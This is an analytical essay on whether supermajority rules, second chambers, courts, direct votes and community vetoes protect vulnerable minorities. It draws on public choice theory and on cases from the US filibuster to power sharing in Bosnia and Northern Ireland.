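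Buchanan and Tullock use the term "external cost" for the cost to a person of decisions that others make against their interests. This cost is highest when any single citizen can decide for the whole community. If anyone in a town could order repairs to their own street at the taxpayers' expense, people would order too many, because their neighbours would pay most of the bill. As the number who must agree rises, fewer decisions go against any given person, so the external cost falls. It reaches zero at unanimity, since nothing can then happen without that person's consent.

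The other is the cost of reaching agreement. This curve rises slowly at first, because if one voter demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. It rises steeply near unanimity, because every voter's consent is needed. Each voter then has a reason to hold out for most of the gains, and many worthwhile bargains fail.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose that in a community of 100 people, the external cost to each person is 50 if 51 must agree, 20 if 67 must agree and zero if everyone must, and that the cost of reaching agreement under those same rules is 10, 20 and 200. The totals are 60, 40 and 200, so a two-thirds rule is the best of the three. With other numbers, 51 votes or even fewer might be best, so simple majority has no special status in this theory.

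Buchanan and Tullock would require more agreement where a decision could take away someone's established rights or property. In such cases, the harm a person can expect from other people's decisions stays high until nearly everyone must agree, and that person might rather leave the matter in private hands than accept a lower threshold. A lower threshold is enough for ordinary public business such as fire safety or mosquito control, because the stakes are smaller.

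The theory's weak point is its treatment of inaction. The curve falls to zero at unanimity because it counts only what other people do through collective decisions. But someone living beside a polluting factory may suffer just as much when its owner vetoes a law against pollution. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge in *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, that failing to act together can mean failing to remove an external cost.

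Their answer was that people who want a change can pay those who would lose by it. In an example from the chapter *The Structure of the Models*, 51 voters would each gain $100 from a measure and 49 would each lose $100. A rule requiring 53 percent would block it, although the gains exceed the losses by $200. But if the 51 can compensate the 49, the measure can pass even if the rule requires unanimity. The 51 would have to pay at least $4,900 of the $5,100 they stand to gain.

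But the voting rule then determines who has to pay. Under unanimity, tenant farmers would have to buy out the landowners, and enslaved people would have to buy their freedom, if they had a vote at all. They lack the money because of the status quo they want to escape.

### Rae's count of disappointments

Douglas Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which voting rule would least often lead a committee to adopt a proposal that a member opposes or reject one that the member supports. He assumed that members vote independently, that each is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and that every such disappointment is equally bad, whether it results from action or inaction.

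Under those assumptions, majority rule gives a member the best chance of getting their way, as Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. In a committee of five that decides by majority, a member can expect to get their way 11 times in 16. This falls to 10 times in 16 if four votes are necessary, and to slightly more than half the time under unanimity. A stricter rule prevents some unwanted changes, but it blocks a larger number of wanted ones, because a minority of opponents can now defeat a majority of supporters.

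Rae and *The Calculus of Consent* therefore differ mainly over whether unwanted change is worse than unwanted stability. If it is, a stricter voting rule may be best. Rae calls these unequal stakes "positional preferences", and *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) notes that they can make any qualified majority rule optimal. Change is clearly worse for a sect facing a ban, but inaction was worse for Black Americans facing lynching.

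Rae's result can also fail when the minority cares more than the majority. If the 49 losers in the $100 example would lose $300 each, majority rule would pass a measure that did $9,600 more harm than good. A supermajority rule would stop it. But if 49 people would gain $300 each from a measure that cost the other 51 people $100 each, majority rule would already block it, and a supermajority rule would make it even harder to pass.

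Schmitz and Tröger studied choices in which neither option is more likely than the other to have intense supporters. They found that majority rule is best if people's preferences are independent, or linked so that people tend to lean the same way. If minorities tend to have more at stake, another rule can do better, but in their model that rule settles close votes at random instead of keeping the status quo. So to justify a bias towards the status quo, one has to show both that minorities tend to have more at stake and that the minorities with the most at stake are usually the ones resisting change.

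The assumption of independent voting matters just as much. Rae points out that three of the five committee members could agree to settle each question among themselves and then vote together. Each would then get their way 12 times in 16 instead of 11. The two outsiders would get theirs only when the bloc agreed with them, which is 8 times in 16. If the bloc always disagreed with them, they would never get their way.

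### Can losers find new allies?

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority more than any other rule, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. Suppose three groups of equal size are dividing a budget of 90, and two take 45 each and leave the third with nothing. Under majority rule, the third group can offer one of the winners 60 and keep 30 for itself. The group that is now left out can then make its own offer, so no group has to lose permanently, and the winners have some reason to treat the losers decently. If changes required three quarters of the votes, either of the original winners could block them, and the third group would be stuck with nothing.

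The result depends on the starting point. If each group already had 30, the three-quarters rule would have stopped any two from taking the third's share. McGann's argument is strongest for people who want above all to avoid the worst outcome and don't know whether the status quo will suit them. Few people can know that over the life of a constitution. The same privacy law, for instance, has very different effects before and after cheap computers become widespread, and a high threshold makes it harder for those who lose from the change to update the law.

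A higher threshold can also take power away from the smallest group. Suppose eight legislators belong to three parties, with three, three and two seats. If five votes are enough, any two parties can govern together, so the smallest party is as useful a partner as the others. If six votes are needed, the two larger parties can pass anything they agree on, and neither ever needs the smallest. The smallest party gets a veto only when the threshold rises to seven.

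In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that only majority rule satisfies a short list of conditions, including treating all voters alike and both options alike. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that supermajority rules still treat all voters alike. But they don't treat both options alike, because one option wins unless a supermajority votes against it, and in practice this helps the voters who prefer that option.

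McGann's mechanism works only if the majority can split, which requires its members to disagree about something and the losers to have something to offer them. These conditions usually hold for budgets, but they may not when 60 percent of a country is united in wanting to suppress the religion of the other 40 percent. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that in such cases majority rule leaves a persistent minority with less power, even though every vote counts equally. Madison's hopes for a large republic also depend on alliances shifting in this way.

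A supermajority rule does not necessarily protect a permanent minority. Under a two-thirds rule, a group making up 40 percent of the voters can block a law against itself, but a group of 12 percent needs allies to do so. This is one reason some constitutions give particular ethnic communities their own veto. A two-thirds rule can also hurt the larger group, because it makes existing oppressive laws harder to repeal.

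### When two chambers act like a supermajority rule

A constitution can have much the same effect as a supermajority rule without containing one. If the median member of one chamber is at 55 on a policy scale and the median member of the other is at 70, each chamber will block the other's attempts to move a policy that lies between those points. *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012) explains that a new law then needs, in effect, the support of more than a bare majority of voters.

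Buchanan and Tullock reached a similar conclusion by asking how few voters could control a legislature. In a country with 100 districts of 100 voters each, 51 voters in each of 51 districts can elect a majority. That is 2,601 of 10,000 voters, or just over a quarter. Even if they agree on very little, they can trade votes, with one district supporting another's dam in return for a subsidy. This works when each group cares much more about its own project than other voters care about stopping it.

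If a second chamber is added and each district in either chamber draws its voters evenly from all the districts of the other, about a quarter of the voters could in principle still control both chambers, provided they lived in the right places. But according to the chapter *The Bicameral Legislature*, replacing one of these voters might take two other people, one for each chamber, so each could hold out for a larger share. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expected organisers to look separately in each chamber for the voters who would accept the smallest share, so that the two groups would overlap only by chance. The coalition would then need a quarter of the voters for each chamber, minus an overlap of one sixteenth, for a total of seven sixteenths, or about 44 percent. To require as much support, a single chamber would need a rule that seven eighths of its members must agree.

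A second chamber's veto is a real obstacle to a group that needs a new law, but a group can still block the repeal of an old one with the support of only about a quarter of the voters. When both sides care equally, they have little reason to trade votes, and a bill needs the support of about half the voters whether there are two chambers or one.

If both chambers represent the same constituencies, the second adds almost nothing except another chance to spot mistakes. If one disciplined party controls both, the second chamber's veto has no separate effect, however different the districts are. A chamber that can only delay bills, such as the House of Lords, doesn't raise the threshold for passing them when the majority can wait.

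No actual legislature has districts that cut across each other as completely as those in the model. In the United States, each senator's state usually contains several whole House districts, and Buchanan and Tullock thought this arrangement gave much less protection. They trusted the president's veto more, because they saw it as a third chamber whose single constituency was the whole country. A president who followed the majority of voters would reject bargains that served only a minority.

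They also noticed that some voters, such as American farmers, are well placed in both chambers and so have a "prefabricated bargain". They were writing just before the Supreme Court decided *Baker v. Carr* (1962), which opened the way to districts of equal population. The farmers' advantage in the House later shrank, but thinly populated farm states still have two Senate seats each.

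## Have vetoes and courts protected vulnerable minorities from majorities?

In theory, a veto helps a vulnerable group only if the group prefers the status quo to what the majority wants. A constitution can also protect a group by forbidding certain outcomes. Levinson (2012), in *Rights and Votes*, treats these methods as two ways of doing the same thing, which makes it easier to compare what legislatures and courts have done for minorities.

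### Forbidding outcomes or sharing power

Levinson, a law professor, calls a rule that forbids an outcome a "right" and an arrangement that gives a group power over decisions a "vote". A constitutional ban on expelling a religious sect is a right. Giving the sect enough seats in the legislature to block its expulsion is a vote, as are supermajority rules, the powers of the US Senate and the right to vote itself. Courts can enforce both kinds of rule.

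Written rights and structural vetoes can sometimes substitute for each other. Madison at first saw little use in a bill of rights because he expected a determined majority to ignore it, and he hoped the structure of government would protect people instead. Slaveholders likewise did not trust a written right to own people, so they relied on Southern strength in Congress. After 1820, Congress generally admitted free and slave states in pairs, which gave the South half the Senate and a veto over any national move against slavery. The arrangement broke down after California joined as a free state in 1850.

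Courts can also protect groups that lack the votes to protect themselves. In a footnote to a 1938 case about milk, the Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might stop ordinary politics from protecting them, and that judges might then need to examine laws more closely. The legal scholar John Hart Ely built a theory of judicial review on this idea in 1980. Critics reply that judges have no neutral way to tell which groups have less than their fair share of power.

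After the Civil War, Black Southerners could briefly vote, and they used their votes to obtain what others later sought from courts. The three Southern states with Black voting majorities banned segregation in public schools and in places open to the public. When the Southern states took the vote from most Black citizens in the 1880s and 1890s, spending on Black schools fell roughly in line with the number of Black voters. In 1964, only 7 percent of eligible Black people in Mississippi were registered to vote, as the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky recalled on Ms. Magazine's *On the Issues with Michele Goodwin*. The Voting Rights Act passed the following year. According to Levinson, Black citizens in the Deep South then began voting in large numbers and got better municipal services, more public jobs and less discriminatory policing.

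No list of rights could have covered all of those gains, since nobody has a constitutional right to a paved street. Votes are more flexible than rights, but they don't guarantee a win and are of little use to a very small group. Some people will also never get a vote. Hardly anyone proposes letting foreigners vote in American elections just because the United States might detain them, so rights are the only protection available to them.

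Many writers share Madison's belief that votes last longer than rights, but Levinson points out that nobody has properly explained why they should. A majority that can ignore a bill of rights can also take away a minority's vote, and the Southern states did both.

Vetoes and courts can also serve a powerful minority. Under apartheid, white South Africans were about 15 percent of the population and owned nearly 90 percent of the land. Their leaders had long dismissed rights that judges could enforce, but came to support them, especially property rights, when majority rule became inevitable.

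### The filibuster and civil rights

A senator's power to block a bill is a vote in Levinson's sense, and for much of the twentieth century white Southern senators used it against Black Southerners. From 1917, the Senate could end debate if two thirds of those voting agreed. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Impact of the Filibuster on Federal Policymaking* (2019), civil rights was the one issue on which the filibuster was a major obstacle in the following decades.

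The House passed an anti-lynching bill in 1922, but a filibuster stopped it in the Senate. Southern senators also used a filibuster to block a bill introduced in 1934, and in 1938 they blocked another with a 30-day filibuster, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. President Franklin Roosevelt would not back such a law. He said Southern Democrats would retaliate by filibustering his New Deal bills, though those bills already faced many filibusters. Congress did not make lynching a federal hate crime until 2022.

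The political scientists Sarah Binder and Steven Smith tried to count the measures that filibusters had killed. They looked for measures that died after debate in the Senate despite evidence that the president and a majority in each chamber had favoured them. Binder reports in Good Authority, a political science site, that they found 30 between 1917 and 1994. Exactly half concerned civil rights, including bills against lynching, poll taxes and housing discrimination.

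Specht (2022), in *Did civil rights bills account for 'half' of the bills successfully filibustered*, asked several other specialists about the share, and they disagreed. Eric Schickler thought half was about right. Gregory Koger said his own, more systematic search had found many more filibusters on other subjects, which brought the share well below half. He added that civil rights filibusters may be easier to trace, because senators often put their position on record by forcing votes they knew they would lose. Gregory Wawro suspected that half was too high but did not think it mattered much, since civil rights bills were still the kind that filibusters most often defeated.

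Any such count leaves out bills that supporters weakened to pass them or never brought up. Wawro told the Senate that he found Binder and Smith convincing when they argued that meaningful civil rights reform would have come sooner without the supermajority rule.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination in employment and in places such as restaurants and hotels, was the first major civil rights bill to pass after its supporters defeated a filibuster. Opponents kept the debate going for more than two months before the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end it.

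The 1966 housing bill fell ten votes short of the two thirds needed to end debate. Its opponents now included Northerners as well as Southerners. Boston Review notes that Everett Dirksen of Illinois led the filibuster, although Northern Republicans had once championed equality under the law and Dirksen himself had helped defeat the filibuster of 1964. In 1968 the Senate voted 65 to 32, the minimum needed, to end debate on another housing bill, and Congress banned most housing discrimination that April. The filibuster therefore delayed the housing law by less than two years, whereas it helped block an anti-lynching law for generations.

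This is strong evidence that a veto can hurt a vulnerable group by blocking help. Besides the filibuster, the obstacles included Southern chairmen of important committees and national majorities that were often slow to take an interest. The record is not evidence that majorities are safe to trust, because in most of the South local white majorities had made or tolerated the laws that Black people needed protection from.

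### Vetoes that helped

Cases in which a veto saved a vulnerable group are harder to find, but some exist. In 1879 the Democrats, who controlled both chambers of Congress, tried to repeal laws that let federal officials supervise elections and protect Black voters in the South. They attached the repeal to bills that funded the government. President Rutherford Hayes vetoed one bill after another, and the main election laws survived. Officials enforced them weakly, however, and Congress repealed most of them in 1894.

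Presidents also vetoed literacy tests for immigrants in 1897, 1913 and 1915. Many supporters of the tests wanted to keep out people from southern and eastern Europe, who had no say in American elections. The vetoes held off the tests for twenty years, until Congress overrode a veto in 1917. Employers who wanted cheap labour also opposed the tests, so a powerful minority was on the same side as a vulnerable one.

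The filibuster has occasionally protected vulnerable minorities too. In 1972 the House passed a bill to restrict busing, the practice of desegregating schools by sending children to ones outside their neighbourhoods. Liberal senators filibustered the bill, and three attempts to end debate failed although each had majority support.

In all these cases the law already gave the group some protection or freedom, and the veto preserved it. The list omits oppressive bills that legislators never proposed because they expected to lose, and nobody can count those. If there were many, vetoes have protected more people than we can tell from the historical record.

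### The Supreme Court and national majorities

A court can strike down an oppressive law already in force, which no legislative veto can do, so many Americans see the Supreme Court as the branch that protects minorities. Dahl's *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) examined whether the Court had protected them from national majorities.

Opinion polls did not exist for most of the Court's history, so Dahl had to assume that when the House, the Senate and the president agreed on a law, they roughly represented a majority of the country. He expected the Court to put up little resistance, because presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average and seldom chose people hostile to their policies.

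In 167 years the Court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law. Dahl looked most closely at 38 cases in which the Court acted within four years of a law's passage, when the majority behind the law might still have been in power. The policy was important to that majority in 23 of these cases, and Congress and the president eventually got their way in 17 of those 23.

Courts have sometimes delayed laws that protect vulnerable people. Congress restricted child labour in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck down that law and then a second one, and upheld a third only in 1941. Dahl counted this as an eventual victory for the majority, but it came too late to protect those who were children in 1916.

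The Court's rulings often benefited people who were not vulnerable. Dahl found fewer than ten cases in which the Court had struck down a federal law to protect basic liberties, such as the rights of people accused of crimes. It had never struck one down for violating the First Amendment, which covers speech and religion. In about fifteen cases it had favoured a privileged group over a weaker one, such as slaveholders over slaves, white people over Black people, or property owners over wage earners.

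These figures cover only federal laws, however, and the greatest threat to a vulnerable minority is often a local majority. Dahl concluded that the Court was most effective when it set limits for officials and state governments. In 1940 the Court allowed public schools to expel children who were Jehovah's Witnesses for refusing to salute the flag, and mobs attacked Witnesses in many towns. In 1943 it reversed itself in a case from West Virginia, giving a small and unpopular sect a protection that it had little hope of winning in local elections.

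The study also predates 1965, when the Court first struck down a federal law on free speech grounds, in a case about communist publications sent from abroad. Vacancies have since become less regular. None arose between 1994 and 2005, while President Trump filled three seats in his first term. *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) calls Dahl's views of the Court "no longer defensible". But if the Court can now resist a national majority for longer, it can also resist laws that a majority passes to help the vulnerable.

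### Striking down laws that protect minorities

Nikolas Bowie, a law professor at Harvard, argues that the Supreme Court has mostly done harm with its power over Congress. In *Written Statement of Nikolas Bowie to the Presidential Commission* (2021), he told President Biden's commission on the Supreme Court that the Court had undermined federal attempts to end hierarchies of race, wealth and status.

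After the Civil War, Congress passed about six laws to secure voting rights, stop political violence and end racial discrimination in places open to the public. The Supreme Court weakened them in the 1870s and 1880s. In 1883 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass lamented that they had been "grievously wounded", according to an opinion article in Newsday. In 2006, Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act by overwhelming majorities. In 2013, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Court struck down the act's formula for deciding which states and counties needed federal approval before changing their election rules.

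Defenders of judicial review often point to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Court ruled segregation in public schools unconstitutional. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee in 2026, Bowie replied that defenders who argue this way confuse two powers. When the Court enforces federal authority against a state, it is not defying Congress, so a country could let judges strike down state laws but not national ones.

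The distinction is sound and fits what Dahl found. But Congress has also passed laws against weak groups. In 1996 it denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, by 342 votes to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2013, one day after its decision in *Shelby County*. In 2008 the Court had ruled that foreigners held at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention in court, although Congress had tried to prevent this. The detainees could not vote, so they had to rely on legal rights for protection.

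Neither ruling went against a strong and settled majority. By 2013 about half of Americans supported same-sex marriage, and the public had long argued over Guantanamo. Levinson concludes that American courts have very rarely enforced rights against what national majorities strongly wanted, and that they usually defer to presidents in wartime. In 1944, for example, the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Judges also know that a president may ignore them, as Abraham Lincoln did in 1861 when the chief justice ruled against the detention of a suspected Confederate supporter.

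So the Court has helped minorities more against a state or town than against the whole country. That help also depends on federal power, because national officials must be willing to enforce a ruling against a state.

### What happened after *Brown*

Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope* (1991) shows how little a ruling can do without those officials. It reports that in the 1963–64 school year, almost ten years after *Brown*, only 1.2 percent of Black children in the eleven states of the former Confederacy went to school with white children.

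The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold funding from schools that discriminated, and in 1965 Congress greatly increased that funding. The share of Black children in school with white children reached 32 percent in 1968–69 and 91 percent in 1972–73. Rosenberg concluded that courts can rarely produce major social reform without help from the other branches.

The timing suggests that the courts also deserve some credit. The steepest rise, from 32 to 86 percent, came between 1968–69 and 1970–71, after the Supreme Court ruled in 1968 and 1969 that school districts had to produce results without further delay. Judges had failed on their own but seem to have succeeded with the help of federal officials. In the border states, where resistance was weaker, more than half of Black children were in school with white children by 1964.

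Supporters of judicial review can add that in 1954 the Court was the only branch able to act. Southern senators could still block any strong civil rights bill. Rosenberg's figures can't show how long they would have kept doing so, or whether the 1964 act would have passed when it did if the Court had upheld segregation.

The legal historian Michael Klarman, whose work Levinson discusses, thinks Southern schools quite possibly would have desegregated without *Brown* if Black Southerners had gained the vote after the Second World War. That is speculation, but what Black voters achieved after the Civil War makes it plausible. Black Southerners would still have needed somebody outside the South to make local officials register them.

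### When voters decide directly

Direct votes let a majority decide without persuading a legislature, so they are another way to test how much checks protect minorities. Barbara Gamble (1997) studied American ballot measures on civil rights, including fair housing, school desegregation and gay rights. Voters approved more than three quarters of the measures that restricted civil rights, but only about a third of all ballot initiatives and popular referendums.

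Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch (2002) studied California ballot measures on all subjects and found less cause for concern. Black, Latino and Asian American voters were usually on the winning side, though Latinos did worse on measures targeting minorities. The two findings are compatible, because a group can be on the winning side on subjects such as parks and bonds and still lose a vote that threatens its rights.

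In 1964 Californians voted by almost two to one for Proposition 14, which cancelled most of the fair housing law their legislature had passed the year before. The US Supreme Court struck down the proposition in 1967. In this case, both legislators and judges protected a minority better than the voters did.

Counting such cases doesn't show that direct votes are worse in general. Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) points out that these studies have no control group, so nobody can tell what a legislature would have done with the same question. It quotes the economist John Matsusaka, who notes that legislatures passed almost all of the South's segregation laws. Comparing states that allow ballot initiatives with states that don't is little better, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, initiatives are much less common in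 the South.

Switzerland allowed a better comparison. In the early 1990s, about four fifths of Swiss municipalities let local citizens vote on each immigrant's application for citizenship. Most voted by a show of hands at a citizens' assembly, and a few used secret ballots. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner 2013), an earlier study of the secret ballots, found that an applicant's country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, while how well applicants spoke the language had almost no effect.

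In 2003 Switzerland's Federal Court ruled against the secret ballots. It reasoned that because applicants had a right to appeal, whoever rejected them had to give reasons, which voters casting secret ballots could not do. Another ruling in 2004 cast doubt on the assemblies, and several cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, then passed laws requiring elected councils to decide on applications. About 600 municipalities had to switch.

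Hainmueller and Hangartner collected data on about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. They compared naturalization rates before and after each municipality switched from direct votes, and accounted for nationwide changes in each year. Under direct votes, about 2 percent of eligible immigrants became citizens each year. The switch raised this rate by 1.2 percentage points, or about 60 percent (95 percent confidence interval 44 to 79 percent). The effect grew over the next three years.

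Several checks support the result. The municipalities that switched showed no unusual trend in the five years before the change. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so better-qualified immigrants could not have rushed to apply once they heard of the change. Some immigrants married to Swiss citizens could apply instead to a federal office, and their naturalization rate did not change.

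Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, who faced the most prejudice, gained the most when councils took over the decisions from citizens. The effect was large where the main anti-immigration party was strong and close to zero where it was weak. Municipal secretaries often said in interviews that councillors had to justify a rejection and knew that a court might review it. After a year with many successful appeals, councils approved more applicants, but appeals made no difference where citizens still voted.

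Councillors may simply have been more tolerant than their voters. Hainmueller and Hangartner had no direct data on councillors' views, but they argue that a general difference in tolerance would have raised approvals for every group and in every kind of municipality. Their argument makes the legal explanation more likely, although the study cannot completely separate the two.

Under the Swiss reform, locally elected councils decided by majority, as voters had, but unlike the voters they had to give reasons to somebody who could overrule them. The reform did not add a veto point, which would probably have made things worse for the applicants because they needed a decision in their favour. If the assembly and the council had both had to approve each applicant, a hostile neighbour would have had two chances to stop them.

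## Do vetoes reserved for particular communities protect them better?

Some constitutions give particular communities a veto, which they can use even when they are heavily outnumbered. Someone then has to decide which communities deserve a veto and who may use it on their behalf.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun, a vice president and later a senator from South Carolina, made the best-known early argument for such vetoes in *A Disquisition on Government*. The book came out in 1851, a year after his death, and is reprinted in the collection *Union and Liberty*.

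Calhoun argued that rulers will oppress the people they rule unless those people can resist. The right to vote lets them resist, but only by making officials obey the majority. The majority then becomes the ruler, and Calhoun saw no reason to expect it to behave better than a king. Even if everyone paid equal taxes, the government could not spend the money equally. Some people would get back more than they paid and want higher taxes, while others would lose from every increase. Interests too small to win alone would combine until they had a majority, and then enrich themselves at everyone else's expense.

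Madison hoped that a large and varied country would make unjust majorities harder to form. Calhoun thought that size and variety made it harder to treat every part of the country equally, and so easier for one part to plunder another. He expected a majority unsure of keeping power to be more oppressive, if anything, so the losers' chance of winning the next election did not reassure him.

Calhoun's remedy was the "concurrent majority". Each major interest would decide separately, by its own majority, and the government could act only if all consented. He answered the objection that nothing would get done by saying that when something must be done, "the necessity of the case will force to a compromise". Liberty Fund's *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021) explains that he trusted the leaders of different regions to find a common good, but only if none of them could win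 without the others.

South Carolina tried a version of this in 1832, when it declared federal tariffs void within the state. Congress agreed to lower the tariffs, but only after President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force. In the conflict over slavery, Southern leaders eventually chose secession. Liberty Fund suggests that people in a deeply polarised country fear that losing one contest means losing everything, so they resort to extreme measures instead of bargaining.

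The minority Calhoun was defending was slaveholders. In 1837 he told the Senate that slavery was "a great good". About 57 percent of South Carolina's people were enslaved in 1850, so a veto for the state would have belonged to a minority of its own people. Calhoun's theory requires the consent of every interest that the government might injure, yet he gave no voice to enslaved people, who had the strongest claim on that ground. His account of how majorities behave can still apply to countries divided by religion or language, but his theory includes no fair way to decide who counts as an interest.

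### Lijphart's case for power sharing

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made a different case for community vetoes in the 1960s and 1970s. He wanted to explain why democracy was stable in countries such as the Netherlands, where religious and political groups led largely separate lives. He called these countries' system "consociational democracy", a form of what people now usually call power sharing.

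*Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures* (Haymond, 2020) describes the four parts of consociational power-sharing. Leaders of all the main communities govern together in a coalition. Each community runs its own affairs as far as possible. The communities share seats and public jobs in proportion to their size, and each can veto decisions that threaten its vital interests, such as its language or religion.

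Communities are given vetoes because they can lose every vote even with their fair share of seats. Losers are unlikely to find the new allies McGann hoped they would if nearly everyone votes for a party from their own community.

Lijphart expected communities to use their vetoes sparingly because each side would fear retaliation, merely having a veto would make a community feel secure, and leaders would see that deadlock hurt everyone (Herenda 2020, *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Democracies*). Critics such as the political scientist Donald Horowitz reply that a veto tempts politicians to present more and more subjects as vital.

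*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025), an article in a journal of the American Political Science Association, cites one finding that supports Lijphart. Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Julian Wucherpfennig found that where the rules prescribe a mutual veto, the groups in government together make up a larger share of the population. The veto may not be the cause, since leaders willing to share power may also be more willing to grant vetoes.

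### How the vetoes work in four countries

The rules differ widely, even among countries that adopted vetoes for similar reasons.

| Veto | Who can use it | Subjects | Who judges its use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, executive (1960–63) | The Greek Cypriot president or Turkish Cypriot vice president | Foreign affairs, defence and security | Nobody | Blocks |
| Cyprus, legislature (1960–63) | A majority of either community's members | Taxes, municipalities and election law | Nobody | Blocks |
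| Belgium, "alarm bell" | Three quarters of the Dutch or French language group in a chamber | Any bill except budgets and laws that need a special majority | The cabinet, which gives an opinion | Delays for up to 30 days |
| Bosnia, "vital national interest" | Three of the five Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in the upper chamber | Anything | The Constitutional Court, if another group objects | Blocks unless the court rejects the claim or all three groups approve the bill |
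| Bosnia, "entity voting" | Two thirds of a chamber's members from either region | Anything | Nobody | Blocks |
| Northern Ireland, "petition of concern" (before 2020) | Any 30 Assembly members | Anything | Nobody | Blocks unless enough unionists and nationalists both agree |

Cyprus adopted its vetoes at independence from Britain in 1960. Turkish Cypriots were about 18 percent of the population and held 15 of the 50 seats in the legislature, and any eight of those members could defeat a tax bill that everyone else supported. In 1961 they blocked tax legislation, mainly to make Greek Cypriot leaders keep promises about separate municipalities and a fixed share of civil service jobs. The Turkish Cypriot vice president also vetoed a plan to mix the two communities throughout the new army.

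In November 1963 President Makarios proposed constitutional changes that would have abolished both vetoes. Fighting broke out the next month. Turkish Cypriots left the government, saying they had been forced out, and thousands fled their homes. The vetoes had let them bargain, but could neither make officials keep promises nor protect anyone once the constitutional order had broken down.

Belgium's alarm bell is much weaker on paper. To trigger it, members of a language group must sign a motion explaining how a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch and French speakers apart from the prime minister, then has 30 days to find a solution. It decides by consensus, and will probably fall if it cannot agree on one.

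Herenda reports that the alarm bell was used only twice up to 2019. In 2010 French speakers used it against a bill to split a bilingual electoral district around Brussels. The governing coalition had already collapsed over the same dispute. The delay did lead to a negotiated settlement, but it took more than a year for the parties to divide the district as part of a wider bargain. Belgium can manage with this weak veto partly because it has a stronger one for the most sensitive laws, such as those on regional powers. These laws need two thirds of all votes and a majority in each language group.

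Bosnia and Herzegovina got its vetoes in the 1995 agreement that ended its war. By 2020, delegates had claimed a threat to a vital national interest only 17 times. Bosniaks, the largest group, made 15 claims, Croats made two and Serbs made none. Serb politicians had an easier method called entity voting, which let two thirds of the lower chamber's members from Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb region, block a bill. According to figures Herenda cites, parliament passed 175 laws from 2006 to 2010, and members from Republika Srpska used entity voting to reject 50 bills.

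According to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*, Serb parties have often used entity voting to weaken the central state and strengthen their own region. Lijphart's argument that everyone fears deadlock fails here, because deadlock does little harm to a party that wants the central government to do less. In 2005 the Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, said the main problem with Bosnia's vetoes was that politicians did not put a measure to the vote if they expected a veto.

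### A veto used against another minority

Northern Ireland's petition of concern comes from the 1998 agreement that largely ended three decades of violence between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. A measure under petition passes only with either a majority of all votes cast, including a majority of each group, or 60 percent of all votes, including at least 40 percent of each group.

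Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017, most of them after 2011. There were fewer disputes than petitions, because members could submit several petitions on one bill. Herenda counts 115 petitions from 2011 to 2016, but these concerned only about 33 bills.

*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* sorts many of the petitions by subject. Some plausibly concerned a community's vital interests, including 13 on justice, nine on the Irish language and four on flags. Others seem not to have, including 19 on welfare reform, seven on planning, five on same-sex marriage and two on abortion. Parts of this list are debatable, since a welfare cut may hurt one community much more than the other.

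The clearest misuse of the veto was against same-sex marriage. In November 2015 a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for it for the first time, but a petition from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) blocked the motion. The party objected on religious and traditional grounds, and gay people belong to both communities. So a veto meant to protect the communities from each other kept a different vulnerable minority from gaining a right. Same-sex couples could not marry in Northern Ireland until 2020, after the UK Parliament legislated while the Assembly was suspended.

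### Who is left out, and who holds the veto

A constitution that names certain groups must also decide how to treat people outside them. In Cyprus, Armenians and Maronites had to join either the Greek or the Turkish community. Belgium's German speakers have no language group of their own in the federal parliament. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, when a petition triggers a vote, members who call themselves neither unionist nor nationalist count towards the overall total but not towards the thresholds for each side. This became more awkward in 2022, when the Alliance Party, which is neither, won 17 of the 90 seats.

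Bosnia goes furthest in excluding other groups, because people outside the three named groups cannot serve in the upper chamber or the three-member presidency. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this rule, and the European Court of Human Rights found it discriminatory in 2009. Bosnia had not changed it by 2025. Roma and Jews are among the country's most vulnerable minorities, and they have less protection than the groups that fought the war.

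In practice, party leaders hold these vetoes, rather than everyone who belongs to a named group. In Northern Ireland, the DUP had enough seats from 2007 to submit a petition without help, and it submitted more than 70, most of them alone. In Bosnia, a different party controlled each of the three groups of delegates in the upper chamber in 2020, so the leaders of three parties could each stop a law. This is less likely in Belgium, where three quarters of a language group must agree and several parties compete within each group.

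Leaders may use a veto for purposes that many in their own community don't share. A former DUP leader said that nationalists had emailed to promise her party their votes over abortion, so opinion on the issue did not split neatly along community lines. In Lebanon, parties have used vetoes to stop electoral reforms aimed at corruption and the trading of favours for votes, so a power meant for vulnerable communities has helped to protect a powerful minority of politicians.

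### Should somebody judge each veto?

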